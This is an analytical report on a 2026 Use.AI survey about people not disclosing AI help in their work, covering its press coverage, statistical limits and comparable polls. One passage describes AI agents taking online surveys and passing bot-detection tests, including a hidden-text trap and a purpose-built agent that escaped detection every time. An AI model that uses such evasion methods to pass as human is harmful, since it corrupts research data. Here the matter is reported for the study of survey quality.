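# The August 2026 survey on publishing AI-made work without saying so

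## What the survey asked and who ran it

On 30 July 2026, Use.AI, a company that sells access to many AI models through one subscription, published a survey about telling readers, clients, employers or teachers that AI helped make a piece of work. The company polled 7,200 adults in the United States, Europe, the United Kingdom and Latin America. Of these, 46% said they would not disclose AI's role in work presented under their own name, while 54% said other people should disclose when they use AI for equivalent tasks.

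Chatbots can now draft an email, a school essay, a business report or a computer program in seconds. The result often shows no sign of where it came from, so the person who asked for it usually decides whether anyone else finds out. Journalists read the two percentages as evidence of a double standard, in which the same person thinks others should disclose their use of AI but does not intend to do so in a similar case.

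The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* is the fullest press account of the survey. It reports that 69% said the work was theirs if they had supplied the instructions and approved the final version, and 74% said so if they had revised AI-generated material. It also reports that 71% said taking responsibility for accuracy was enough to claim authorship.

Searches have found neither the original press release nor the questionnaire, so Use.AI's questions have to be inferred from news articles. Those articles disagree about how much of the work AI had done, which changes the meaning of the 46%.

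AI-made work is work whose words, images or code came mainly from an AI system, even if a person gave the instructions and approved the result. AI-assisted work is work made mainly by a person who used AI for part of it, such as editing or research. If a consultant asks a chatbot for a ten-page market analysis, reads it, changes a paragraph and sends it to the client, the analysis is AI-made. If the consultant writes the ten pages and has a chatbot tidy the grammar, the analysis is AI-assisted. Many real cases fall in between, such as when a person writes the outline, a chatbot fills it in and the person rewrites half of it.

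Researchers can ask separately about tasks where AI helped with a part and tasks where it did most or all of the work. The research organisation Epoch AI did this for *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, surveying 1,106 employed US adults, and found that tasks of the second kind were rare. But respondents also said they had used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, and had heavily reworked or redone just 5%. So even in a report that a person mostly wrote, the AI portion may well have gone in almost unchanged. A question about whether AI "played a role" covers everything from a grammar check to a ten-page analysis, and someone who wouldn't mention the grammar check might still disclose the analysis.

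### Use.AI's business and what its release left out

Use.AI dates from 2025. In a February 2026 product announcement, *Use.AI Simplifies AI Work by Unifying Top Models in One Platform*, it advertised a single workspace with more than 25 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Subscribers can give the same task to several models, compare the outputs and continue with the one they prefer. Use.AI said the product was for professionals, creators and teams, and listed long-form writing, coding and research among its intended uses.

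These people put their names on what they make. In *Use.AI*, an interview for the business site Pulse 2.0, Chowdhry asked the company's head, Ihor Herasymov, for a customer success story. Herasymov described a YouTube creator who had drafted, refined and finalised a video script entirely with the product, switching between models for structure, dialogue and tone. By that description, the script was AI-made, and Herasymov offered it as an example of the efficiency the company wants to enable.

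The Next Web pointed out that a company in Use.AI's position has a commercial interest in making AI use seem normal. The ownership figures suit that interest, since a subscription is easier to sell to people who believe that what they make with it is theirs. It is less clear which answer on disclosure would suit Use.AI. Customers might pay more for a tool they can use without telling anyone, but they might also use it more if colleagues and clients accepted it openly. The company's interest is a reason to want to see the survey's method, but it doesn't show that the numbers are wrong.

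An earlier survey gives a better idea of how Use.AI uses polling. Sandle (2026) reported in Digital Journal in April on the company's poll of 5,800 professionals. It found that 58% preferred a single platform with several AI models to switching between separate tools, 52% said switching created unnecessary friction, and 57% valued being able to compare outputs from several models in one interface. These preferences describe Use.AI's own product fairly completely. The answers may be sincere, but a company that publishes such results is plainly doing marketing as well as research, and it chooses which questions to ask.

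According to The Next Web, the July press release gave neither the margin of error nor the sampling method. Use.AI could have found its 7,200 respondents in any number of ways, from a random draw to a pop-up shown to its own subscribers. The Next Web also doesn't report how many respondents came from each region or whether Use.AI weighted the answers to match each place's population. It reports that the gap between what people do themselves and what they expect of others holds for all ages and regions, but it gives no figure for any age group or country.

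Other organisations publish such details. Epoch AI released the weighting, full questionnaire and data for *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*, its 2026 survey of over 2,000 US adults with the polling firm Ipsos. The software company Atlassian, despite its commercial motive, also described its methods in *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*. It gave the dates of its experiment, the number and type of participants (961 full-time US knowledge workers) and a description of what they had to judge.

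### How the claim changed in the press

On 2 August, the technology site TechRadar published *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* (Cawley, 2026). According to the rest of the headline, these adults would not mention AI's part "despite believing other people should do just that". A day later, the customer-experience consultancy Renascence posted *AI Transparency Double Standard* (2026), a short briefing based on TechRadar's article. The finding changed in three respects between The Next Web's account, the TechRadar headline and the briefing.

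The least serious error is in the size of the number. Cawley's article gives the correct 46% in its text and rounds it up to half only in the headline. In a sample of 7,200, the difference is 288 people. The Next Web's "nearly half" is accurate. Renascence wrote "roughly half" and then "~50%" in a list of key numbers, so its briefing never gives the real figure.

The reports also differ on how much of the work AI did, which matters much more. The body of The Next Web's article says the 46% would not reveal that AI "played a role" in their work, which could mean either AI-assisted or AI-made work. TechRadar's headline has "created mainly by AI" and Renascence has "predominantly" generated by AI, both of which cover only AI-made work. The narrower wording may not be the headline writer's mistake, since The Next Web's own opening sentence refers to "AI-generated work". Without the questionnaire,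 nobody outside the company can tell which version is closer to what respondents saw. The ownership questions lend TechRadar some support, because they concern people who gave instructions and approved a result, or who revised material that AI had generated, and both sound like AI-made work. If the disclosure question was framed the same way, the headline was right on this point and The Next Web's body text was too loose. If it wasn't, the headline made people who would not disclose a grammar check look willing to present an AI-written report as their own.

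There was also a smaller shift, from presenting work to publishing it. In The Next Web's account, respondents were talking about work "presented under their own name", which would include a memo to a manager. TechRadar and Renascence both described respondents as publishing the work. Cawley mentions differences between settings such as private emails and school or professional reports, but gives no figures for them. Most people would presumably feel less need to declare AI's help in a note to a friend than in a school report, so a single percentage for all settings is hard to interpret.

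The third change turned two totals into a claim about individuals. Use.AI reported that 46% of the sample would not disclose their own AI use and 54% thought others should disclose theirs. Readers can't tell from these totals how many people gave both answers, and none of the three accounts gives that number. The Next Web's headline keeps the groups apart ("nearly half" would hide their use, "most" say others should not), although its final paragraph says people are "overwhelmingly" in favour of disclosure, "just not by them", and "overwhelmingly" is a strong word for 54%. TechRadar's "despite believing" implies that the people who would stay silent also think others should disclose. Renascence says so explicitly, attributing that belief to "the same respondents". Its briefing later refers to "a majority of the same respondents", which is true of the whole sample, but few readers would take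 it that way after the opening.

Renascence also added a finding that does not appear in the reported results. It wrote in its briefing that people were unwilling to disclose "particularly when they had invested effort in crafting the prompt or refining the result". The reported figures on instructing and revising concern whether people feel the work is theirs. Cawley's article calls that attitude "authorship by direction", meaning that people claim work as their own because they instructed the AI and revised or approved the output. People who feel this way may also be the ones who don't disclose, but the published figures do not connect the two. The briefing's title says half of adults "skip disclosure", but Use.AI asked people what they would do rather than observing what they did.

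### The company's other surveys in 2026

Use.AI published at least seven surveys between April and September 2026, with more than 67,000 respondents in total if nobody took part twice. All but the April poll on model preference touch on disclosure or related topics.

| Month | Respondents | Result closest to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| May | 10,214 professionals | 58% had used AI in work that directly influenced a business decision without formally disclosing it in internal reporting systems |
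| June | about 6,300 adults | 34% sometimes struggled to tell their own ideas from ones AI had suggested |
| June | 12,657 respondents | 35% would think less of a colleague, classmate or creator on discovering AI help that the person had not clearly disclosed |
| June | 15,400 respondents | 41% would trust someone less on discovering that expert-sounding advice was heavily AI-generated and undisclosed |
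| July | 7,200 adults | 46% would not disclose AI's role in their own work; 54% said others should |
| September | 9,684 workers | 39% had submitted AI-assisted work without mentioning it |

The percentages do not form a series, because the company changed the population, the question and the kind of work each time. In the June survey of 12,657 people, for example, 46% worried that others might take their writing for AI text. That figure is unrelated to the 46% in July.

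In its May release, *Companies are losing track of how AI shapes workplace decisions*, Use.AI attributed the gap in reporting mainly to AI features built into ordinary office software, and less to deliberate concealment. An employee who accepts a suggested sentence in a word processor may never think to report it. This is a plausible explanation for what people fail to record, but it fits the July question less well, because those respondents were considering work they knew AI had played a role in and said they would not reveal it.

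The June survey of 12,657 people is relevant to the difference between AI-assisted and AI-made work, because 62% said that using AI for editing, brainstorming or research should count as normal digital literacy. People who think so could easily see no more need to mention such help than to mention a spellchecker. If the July question was as broad as The Next Web's wording suggests, some of them are probably among the 46%. Respondents were stricter about advice. *How AI is fueling the expert without expertise economy*, also from June, is the source of the 41% who would trust someone less, and its question specified advice that AI had "heavily" generated. Use.AI described no method for that survey either.

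The September survey is the most similar to the July one, but it asked about past conduct instead of intentions. Mealha reported the results for Euronews in *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are*. The survey found that 39% had submitted AI-assisted work without mentioning it, 30% had accepted praise for work that AI had substantially produced, and 64% had used AI to complete work they could not have done on their own. The difference between the 39% and July's 46% does not show that people are slightly more honest than they expect to be, because the September respondents were all workers and the other 61% includes those who had never used AI at work and so had nothing to mention.

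Mealha also asked Herasymov whether employees should have to tell their employers. Herasymov opposed a duty to report every interaction with AI, because it would become impractical as the tools spread through everyday software. Herasymov said employees should instead disclose AI's help when it "materially shaped the substance of the work", meaning that a large share of an analysis, recommendation, presentation, piece of code or other consequential output came from it. Herasymov said this would let managers assess the result and see how much of it the employee contributed, and that whoever submits the work must still understand it and be able to defend it.

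This position is stricter than one might expect from the seller of the tool. The Next Web reported in the summer that Herasymov took the July results as evidence that people already see themselves as authors when they guide AI. The September threshold is compatible with that view, but it treats disclosure as a separate question from authorship. If they gave the instructions for an AI-written analysis and approved the final version, 69% of the July respondents would call the work their own. By Herasymov's test, an employee who did the same should still tell the employer that AI wrote it.

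## What the figures can and cannot show

Testing the claim of a double standard requires knowing what percentage of respondents would not disclose their own use of AI but think other people should disclose theirs. Use.AI's two totals only narrow that percentage to a very wide range.

Out of every 100 respondents, 46 would stay silent about AI and 54 want others to disclose it. Between 0 and 46 of them could belong to both groups. The overlap cannot exceed 46 because only 46 would stay silent, and it could be zero because 46 and 54 add up to exactly 100. The figures would guarantee some overlap only if they added up to more than 100.

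Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. If a share *a* of respondents gave one answer and a share *b* gave another, the share who gave both is at least max(0, *a* + *b* − 100%) and at most min(*a*, *b*). For the July survey, the minimum is max(0, 46 + 54 − 100) = 0% and the maximum is min(46, 54) = 46%.

### Three ways to fill in the table

With a joint share of zero, the answers look like this (all figures are percentages of the sample):

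| | Others should disclose | Others need not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would not disclose | 0 | 46 | 46 |
| Would disclose | 54 | 0 | 54 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

Use.AI's published totals could come from a population with no double standard. The 54% who expect disclosure could all be people who would disclose their own use, and the other 46% could be people who would neither disclose nor expect it of others. There is also no gap between the totals, because 54% expect disclosure and as many as 54% would provide it.

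With the largest possible joint share, the same totals give a very different table:

| | Others should disclose | Others need not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would not disclose | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| Would disclose | 8 | 46 | 54 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

TechRadar's headline, taken literally, describes this case. But it is hard to believe that 7,200 real people answered as the bottom row implies. Of the 54% who would disclose their own use, only about one in seven (8% of the sample) think others should do the same. The rest, nearly half the sample, would hold themselves to a stricter rule than they apply to anyone else.

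If the two answers had nothing to do with each other, the joint share would be 46% of 54%, or about 25%:

| | Others should disclose | Others need not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would not disclose | 25 | 21 | 46 |
| Would disclose | 29 | 25 | 54 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The answers are probably related, since someone who sees no need to mention their own AI use will tend not to expect others to mention theirs. For the joint share to exceed 25%, people who would stay silent would have to want disclosure from others more often than people who would disclose. So the true share is more likely below 25% than above it, though this is a guess about how people reason. Even 15% would be more than a thousand respondents, which would be worth reporting.

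The minimum changes if some people were undecided. The press accounts don't mention an "unsure" option, but suppose 15% chose one when asked about their own work. Then 46% would stay silent and only 39% would disclose. Since 54% want others to disclose, at least 15% of the sample would want disclosure from others without committing to it themselves. This minimum always equals the undecided share because Use.AI's two totals add to 100, so 5% unsure would give a minimum of 5%. But those people could all be undecided, so the share who would stay silent themselves while wanting others to disclose could still be zero.

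Only a cross-tabulation, which counts how many respondents gave each pair of answers, could settle this. Use.AI already has the data to produce one quickly if it asked the same people both questions. If it asked each question to a different half of the sample, the joint share can't be calculated from this survey.

### Sampling error and the make-up of the sample

Even if Use.AI published the table, its figures would describe 7,200 respondents, while the headlines are about adults in general. For a random sample, statisticians can calculate how far a percentage is likely to differ by chance from the population's true figure. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share and *n* the number of respondents. With *p* = 0.46 and *n* = 7,200, it is about 1.2 percentage points either way, meaning that about 95 in 100 random samples of that size would give a percentage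 within 1.2 points of the true figure.

That formula assumes that the participants were a random sample. Use.AI's sample was probably opt-in, meaning that people volunteered for the survey or a panel. No country has a central register of email addresses from which to invite people at random, as the European Survey Research Association points out in *Reporting on Opinion Polls in the Mass Media* (2026). Random recruitment for an online survey has to start offline, which is slow and expensive, so many pollsters use volunteers instead.

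A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 52% of people who use AI would stay silent about it, and 22% of people who don't use it say they would stay silent if they did. An online survey about AI attracts AI users, so suppose they make up 80% of the sample. The result is 0.80 × 52 + 0.20 × 22 = 46%, the figure Use.AI reported. If only 55% of the population uses AI, the true figure is 0.55 × 52 + 0.45 × 22 = 38.5%. The survey is off by 7.5 points, more than six times the calculated margin of error. Surveying ten times as many people would shrink that margin to 0.4 points, but the result would still be off by 7.5 points if the sample had the same share of AI users.

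Weighting can correct such a sample only if the pollster uses the right variables. Adjusting for age and sex would remove some of the excess of AI users, because young people use AI more, but the rest would remain unless the pollster also knew and corrected for AI use. ESRA says that the success of an adjustment depends on the statistical model and the relevance of its variables. It rejects some online companies' claim that better modelling makes up for a volunteer sample.

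The economists Dominitz and Manski (2024) have proposed that pollsters report a total margin of error that covers both sampling error and every other kind of error. They base it on the mean square error, which is the sampling variance plus the square of the bias. In the example above, the square root of that sum is 7.5 points, almost all of it from bias. To use this method, a pollster has to say how large the bias could plausibly be, and outsiders have no basis for estimating that for the July survey.

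The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main US professional body for pollsters, amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June. Under the code, a report on an opt-in survey may give a measure of precision only if it describes the underlying model in detail. Otherwise the report must say that it gives no measure of precision, that the sample was not random, and how this may affect the conclusions. In May, the pollster Gary Langer reminded the association's conference that AAPOR has called a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading" (*Opt-in Online Research*, 2026).

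If the sample was opt-in, Use.AI was right not to print a margin of error, though The Next Web complained that it was missing. The more serious omissions are other details that AAPOR requires on release: the exact wording of the questions, where the respondents came from, whether anyone paid them, how the pollster weighted the answers and how it checked their quality.

ESRA's statement is addressed to journalists and is blunter. It says that before reporting a poll they should find out who could have been in the sample, how the pollster selected people, how many it invited and how many answered. If the pollster can't answer all four questions, ESRA says, journalists should not report the results. Press accounts of the July survey give the number of people who answered and only partly describe who could have been in the sample. ESRA also asks for "great caution" with findings that suit whoever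 paid for them, and advises journalists to compare surprising results with other studies.

The 46% may still be right. Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's head of survey methods, said in its *Q&A* (2026) on the state of polling that opt-in and random polls may give similar results when measuring all adults' opinion on a topic. The serious errors in opt-in polls have involved young adults and rare behaviours and beliefs. A question that splits the sample nearly in half is less prone to such errors. The reported finding that the pattern holds for all ages is less certain, since it depends on how well the survey represented young adults.

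### Careless, dishonest and automated respondents

Volunteer surveys usually pay a little, and some people take them only for the money. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes how Pew tested how common this is with an opt-in survey of 11,114 US adults in November 2024. The survey included four questions to which practically everyone's true answer is no. One asked about a social network Pew had invented, and another about payments from a government agency that closed in 1920. A tenth of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% said yes to at least one of the four questions.

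Bogus respondents tend to answer "yes" whatever the question. In Pew's survey, 7% of the sample said yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% of respondents in random samples in an earlier Pew study. Removing everyone who had failed a trap question reduced the 7% to 1%. But Mercer found no method that reliably separates bogus respondents from honest ones, and matching names against voter records made matters worse because it removed many honest people who had declined to give an address.

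The habit of saying yes to everything could create an apparent double standard. Suppose Use.AI asked "Would you present AI work as your own without saying so?" and "Should other people disclose their use of AI?" Anyone who said yes to both would be counted as holding a double standard. If 7% of the sample did so out of habit and everyone else answered consistently, the joint share would be 7%. Had the first question been "Would you disclose?", the same people would have looked consistent. Readers therefore need the questionnaire to interpret the cross-tabulation. The high agreement with Use.AI's statements about ownership, between 69% and 74%, could also partly reflect this habit.

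According to *Public opinion trends in American society*, the political scientist Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that a fairly basic AI bot could pass nearly all the filters that online surveys commonly use, and could alter the surveys' results. He did not show how many such bots were taking surveys, and researchers have disagreed about that since.

The most careful count so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They took 12 tests meant to tell AI agents from people and tried them on 211 people whom they had watched take the survey in person. Several popular tests didn't work, because real people failed them or agents passed them. Five did, including a check of typing rhythm and an instruction in transparent text that agents read but people can't see. Only 2.4% of the 211 people failed any of the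 five.

On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks that stopped taking new customers at the end of July 2026, 41% of respondents failed. On the six other online platforms, between 6% and about 20% failed. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers, rather than machines. Zhang and colleagues also commissioned an agent from a designer who knew all the tests and could practise on the survey. It escaped detection every time, but completing each survey cost $6.23 and paid $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, observe that this leaves economics as the main protection, and that the cost of running agents has been falling fast.

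Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average was 2.47 among respondents who had failed the tests and 1.04 among those who had passed. The average on Mechanical Turk was far above that of the verified humans, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed the suspect answers. Suspect respondents are thus more lenient about AI than other people, and that leniency would affect the results of a survey on hiding AI's role, such as the July survey.

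Other researchers think the alarm is exaggerated. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on an April 2026 study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies appeared to be non-human. On Mechanical Turk the share was about 16%, which Gordon attributed mostly to old-fashioned scripts rather than AI. Prolific paid for the study, and Westwood objected that nobody outside the company can check its detection tool. Gordon's view that careless and dishonest humans are a bigger problem than AI agents fits Pew's results well.

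Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish three things: people who get AI to help with an answer, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that operate on a panel with no person involved. They argue that critics have shown the first two and warned of the third, for which there is little evidence. (Gordon is one of the co-authors, and Rothschild used to advise Prolific.) The distinction explains some high figures. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in mid-2025 and suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They counted anyone who seemed to have had AI help with at least one written answer, including help with grammar. If Use.AI's respondents only had to click on an option, most would have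 had no reason to ask a chatbot.

Even modest contamination would matter. If 10% of the July responses did not come from attentive people, the share of attentive respondents who said they would not disclose would be between 40% and 51%. The low end assumes that all of the contaminated responses were "would not disclose", and the high end assumes that none were.

Use.AI may not know either. In the talk at AAPOR's conference, Langer described two surveys that the polling company YouGov ran in 2024 for the Bible Society, a British charity. The surveys seemed to show a rise in churchgoing among young people. YouGov later found that it had not applied some of its anti-fraud measures properly, and that fraudulent respondents had moved the key result by a few points. The Bible Society said it had no access to YouGov's anti-fraud systems and had relied on the company's assurances.

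### What respondents were picturing

Honest, attentive people can also give answers that don't mean what they seem to. ESRA lists common ways a questionnaire can influence its results, including leading phrases, missing answer options and earlier questions. Question order could easily have affected the answers in July. A respondent who has just agreed that work is theirs if they gave the instructions and approved the result may see less reason to mention AI in the next answer. The verb matters too, since "hide" sounds guiltier than "not mention". Langer cited 2026 research by Pape and Price that found larger wording effects in opt-in panels than in random ones.

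The July question was also hypothetical, so respondents each had to imagine their own situation. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) found that willingness to disclose varied widely and often depended on circumstances. One participant would "absolutely mention" AI if it had generated almost everything, because silence would mean taking undeserved credit. Another said they don't usually tell people when they use AI for emails. Some would tell colleagues but not clients. One was proud of the work but would still be careful about disclosing AI use because of the stigma.

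A respondent's answer to "Would you disclose?" could depend on which case came to mind, and a different case may come to mind when the question is about other people. A respondent might think of their own tidied-up emails and then, when asked about others, of a student handing in a chatbot's essay. They would answer that they wouldn't disclose but others should, and so count towards the share who gave both answers. Yet they may believe that everyone, including themselves, should disclose AI-made work and that nobody needs to disclose small edits. The Next Web says that the question about others concerned "equivalent tasks". This wording helps if respondents saw it and were given a specific task, but does little if the task was simply "work".

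Someone who thinks everybody should disclose, themselves included, may still admit that they probably wouldn't. They would give the same answers to Use.AI's two questions as someone who thinks the rule applies only to other people. To tell them apart, a survey would also have to ask respondents what they themselves *should* do.

### Answers that make people look good

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give survey answers that make one look good. Hiding AI's part in one's work sounds a little dishonest, so some people who would hide it will have told Use.AI that they would disclose it. Expecting disclosure from others sounds principled and takes no effort. The bias would therefore make the 46% too low and the 54% too high. It could raise or lower the joint share.

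A study of students gives some idea of how large underreporting could be. *Underreporting of AI Use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago in the winter of 2024–25. It used indirect questioning, a technique for studying behaviour that people may not want to admit to. Students answered the same questions about themselves and about their peers, on the theory that people don't mind reporting a friend's embarrassing behaviour. About 60% said they used AI, and the figure for their peers was about 90%. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas said the gap was just as clear in how often people used it. The largest group of students put their own use at zero to one day a week, while the median answer for peers was four to five days.

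The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use* explains that the two sets of answers should agree on average if students are honest about themselves and well informed about each other, because respondents and peers are the same population. To find out why the answers didn't agree, the researchers showed the gap to other students, 98 of them according to The Hechinger Report, an education news organisation, and asked for explanations. Many said that admitting to AI use would mean admitting to being lazy or unable to do the coursework alone, and one thought students feared expulsion. Ling and colleagues concluded that social desirability bias was a key driver of the gap. Imas thinks the true share of users is close to 90%, partly from seeing ChatGPT open on students' laptops in class.

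The rival explanation is that students overestimate how much their peers use AI. The Hechinger Report compares the result with research showing that students often overestimate how much their peers drink, use drugs and have sex. Students see AI on campus and hear people talk about it, so a minority of heavy users could make its use look universal. Some students gave this explanation for the gap, but all who explained it were guessing about other people's motives. Without records of actual use, the study cannot show how much of the 30-point gap comes from shame and how much from misperception.

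The meaning of the 90% also depends on the exact question. The Hechinger Report describes it as the share of students who believed that the average student uses AI. If 60% of students use AI, then the average student does, so every respondent could correctly say yes. In the university's account, the 90% is instead an estimate of how many peers use AI, which does conflict with the 60%. The answers about days per week are better evidence of a conflict, since a typical student can't use AI both about once a week and on most days.

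Evidence from Vietnam agrees with the Chicago study. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used a list experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates. In this design, respondents say only how many statements on a list apply to them, and a random half get a list with the sensitive statement added. The difference between the two averages gives the share of respondents to whom the sensitive statement applies, without exposing anyone. The experiment showed that students concealed cheating with AI when asked directly. However, *The Social Desirability Atlas* warns that these methods sometimes confuse respondents or make a subject seem more sensitive.

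Both student studies measured use, whereas Use.AI asked about disclosure, and its respondents were not all students. In the podcast, Imas said that the bias would run the other way in a workplace that encourages AI, where people who avoid it might claim to use it more than they do. But saying that you would disclose AI use is probably the respectable answer in both settings, because hiding it looks dishonest where people frown on AI and pointless where they approve. More people would therefore probably stay silent than told Use.AI they would. An excess of AI users in the sample could have pushed the 46% in the opposite direction, and nobody outside the company can tell which error is larger.

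## How often people hide AI use, in other polls and in published work

In other polls, the share of respondents who said they hide their use of AI ranges from about a tenth to more than half. Most of those pollsters published more about their methods than Use.AI did.

The lowest figure for hidden AI use comes from YouGov's June 2026 poll of Americans, in which 11% said they had submitted work that AI produced as their own. Among those under 30, 21% said so. The highest comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* gives its global figure as 57% of workers. In a poll by Slingshot, a maker of workplace software, 45% of employees kept their AI use quiet, according to BetaNews' *Almost half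 of Gen Z hide their AI use at work*.

People are keener on disclosure when they are the audience. In Meltwater and YouGov's *Trust in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of seven countries, 86% said it was important for content to state whether AI had created it. In a separate YouGov poll in Britain, majorities wanted journalists to disclose almost every listed use of AI. *How would Americans react if they learned AI was used* (Kennedy, 2025) reports that Pew Research Center asked people to imagine learning afterwards that AI had done something, such as making a painting they really liked. Reactions to all seven scenarios leaned negative, though many people said their view would not change. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) cites another Pew result from 2025, that 76% thought it important to know whether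 text they are reading is AI-generated.

| Poll | Respondents | Fieldwork | What the pollster asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US | 1,126 adult citizens from an opt-in panel | 26–29 June 2026 | Having submitted work that AI produced as one's own | 11% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Over 32,000 workers in 47 countries | November 2024 to January 2025 | Having "presented AI-generated content as their own" | 57% |
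| Slingshot, in BetaNews | 500 US adults | Not reported | Keeping one's AI use at work quiet | 45% |
| Pew, in Russell and colleagues | 5,023 US adults from a randomly recruited panel | 9–15 June 2025 | Importance of knowing whether text is AI-generated | 76% |
| Meltwater and YouGov | 9,869 adults in seven countries, online | 26 February to 5 March 2026 | Importance that content "explicitly states if it was created using generative AI" | 86% |
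| YouGov, Britain | 2,014 adults, online | 19–20 February 2026 | Whether journalists should disclose each of several uses of AI | 49% to 91% |

### Why the polls disagree

Much of the gap between 11% and 57% arises because the two figures cover different groups. YouGov's 11% is a share of all adult citizens, including people who have no job or never use AI. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2025), 38% of US adults thought they interacted with AI less often than several times a week. The 57% is almost certainly a share of workers who use AI in their jobs. According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page for the study, 58% of employees intentionally use AI at work, so if 57% of all employees had hidden their use, nearly every user would have hidden it.

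A rough conversion to a share of all adults brings the two polls closer. The US summary from the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) gives 50% for American workers. If 58% of American employees use AI at work, as in the worldwide sample, and about 60% of adults have a job, that is about 17% of all adults (0.50 × 0.58 × 0.60). This is still higher than YouGov's 11%, but no longer more than four times as high.

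Wording probably explains some of the remaining difference. YouGov's respondents admitted to submitting work that AI "produced", which sounds like AI-made work. The Australian summary from the University of Melbourne and KPMG similarly labels its 51% as having "presented AI-generated content as their own". But HCAMag describes the same 51% as workers who were not transparent about using AI or avoided revealing it. Someone who had a chatbot tidy a report and didn't mention it would fit HCAMag's description but not the summary's label. The two descriptions suggest that the 51% combines several kinds of conduct, some involving only AI-assisted work.

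The polls also cover different periods. YouGov's 11% includes anyone who has passed off a chatbot's memo as their own even once. Slingshot's 45% describes usual behaviour, and Use.AI's 46% is a prediction about future behaviour. A question about ever having done something should produce a higher figure than one about usual behaviour, but YouGov's figure is the lowest, so other differences between the polls must have outweighed this one.

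The share also varies widely by country. The University of Melbourne and KPMG put it at 87% in their summary for China and 43% in their summary for New Zealand. Use.AI's single figure for all its regions could mask differences that large.

Slingshot's poll is the weakest of the three, but it is the only one that gives people's reasons for keeping quiet about using AI. Younger workers who kept quiet mostly worried about how others would judge them. Older ones most often saw no need to mention it, the reason given by 44% of millennials, 57% of Generation X and 47% of baby boomers. These percentages come from small groups. If 45% of 500 respondents kept quiet and the four generations were about equal in size, each group would have had about 56 people, and the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points even for a random sample. Still, many of the people who kept quiet evidently weren't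 trying to hide anything.

Support for disclosure depends heavily on how much of the work AI does. In YouGov's British poll, 91% wanted journalists to disclose AI use in an article published without a human editor's involvement. With a human editor, 80% wanted this for news and 82% for opinion pieces. Support fell to 71% for article summaries, 60% for using AI to come up with ideas and 49% for proofreading.

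Use.AI's 54% lies between the British figures for ideas and for proofreading. Its respondents may have been picturing light help, and may also have been thinking of colleagues and friends, from whom people could expect less than from newspapers. The 86% in the survey by Meltwater and YouGov has a similar limitation, because the question concerned content such as videos, images and sounds, and the report discusses the answers as advice for brands, to which Meltwater sells media monitoring.

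None of these polls can replace Use.AI's missing cross-tabulation. The 57% who concealed AI use come from a survey of workers in 47 countries, while the 86% who wanted disclosure come from a survey of adults in seven countries more than a year later. Applying the Fréchet formula to these figures would put the share who both concealed AI use and wanted disclosure at 43% or more. Using YouGov's 11% instead would lower that minimum to zero.

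### Disclosures in scientific papers

Polls on concealment depend on people admitting to it, so social desirability bias probably lowers all their estimates. Counting disclosures in finished work avoids that problem but requires estimating how many authors who disclosed nothing used AI.

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the full text of 75,172 scientific papers published since the start of 2023, in a dataset ending in June 2025. Of these, 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in the first quarter of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. For that 2025 quarter alone, He and Bu estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

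He and Bu estimated AI use from chatbots' tendency to favour certain words. They treated a large group of abstracts as a mixture of human and AI text. A word's expected frequency in the mixture is (1 − α)*H* + α*A*, where *H* is its frequency in human writing, *A* is its frequency in AI writing and α is the AI share. As an invented example, suppose "intricate" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human abstracts and 21 of every 1,000 AI ones. If it now appears in 5 of every 1,000, then 1 + 20α = 5, and α is 20%. He and Bu did this with all adjectives at once, choosing the α that made the observed frequencies most likely. Their ratio implies an α of about 17% for early 2025.

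That estimate applies to the papers as a group and can't identify which ones contain AI text. The method also can't distinguish a paper that a chatbot polished from one it largely wrote. He and Bu caution that the method may mistake formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, for AI text.

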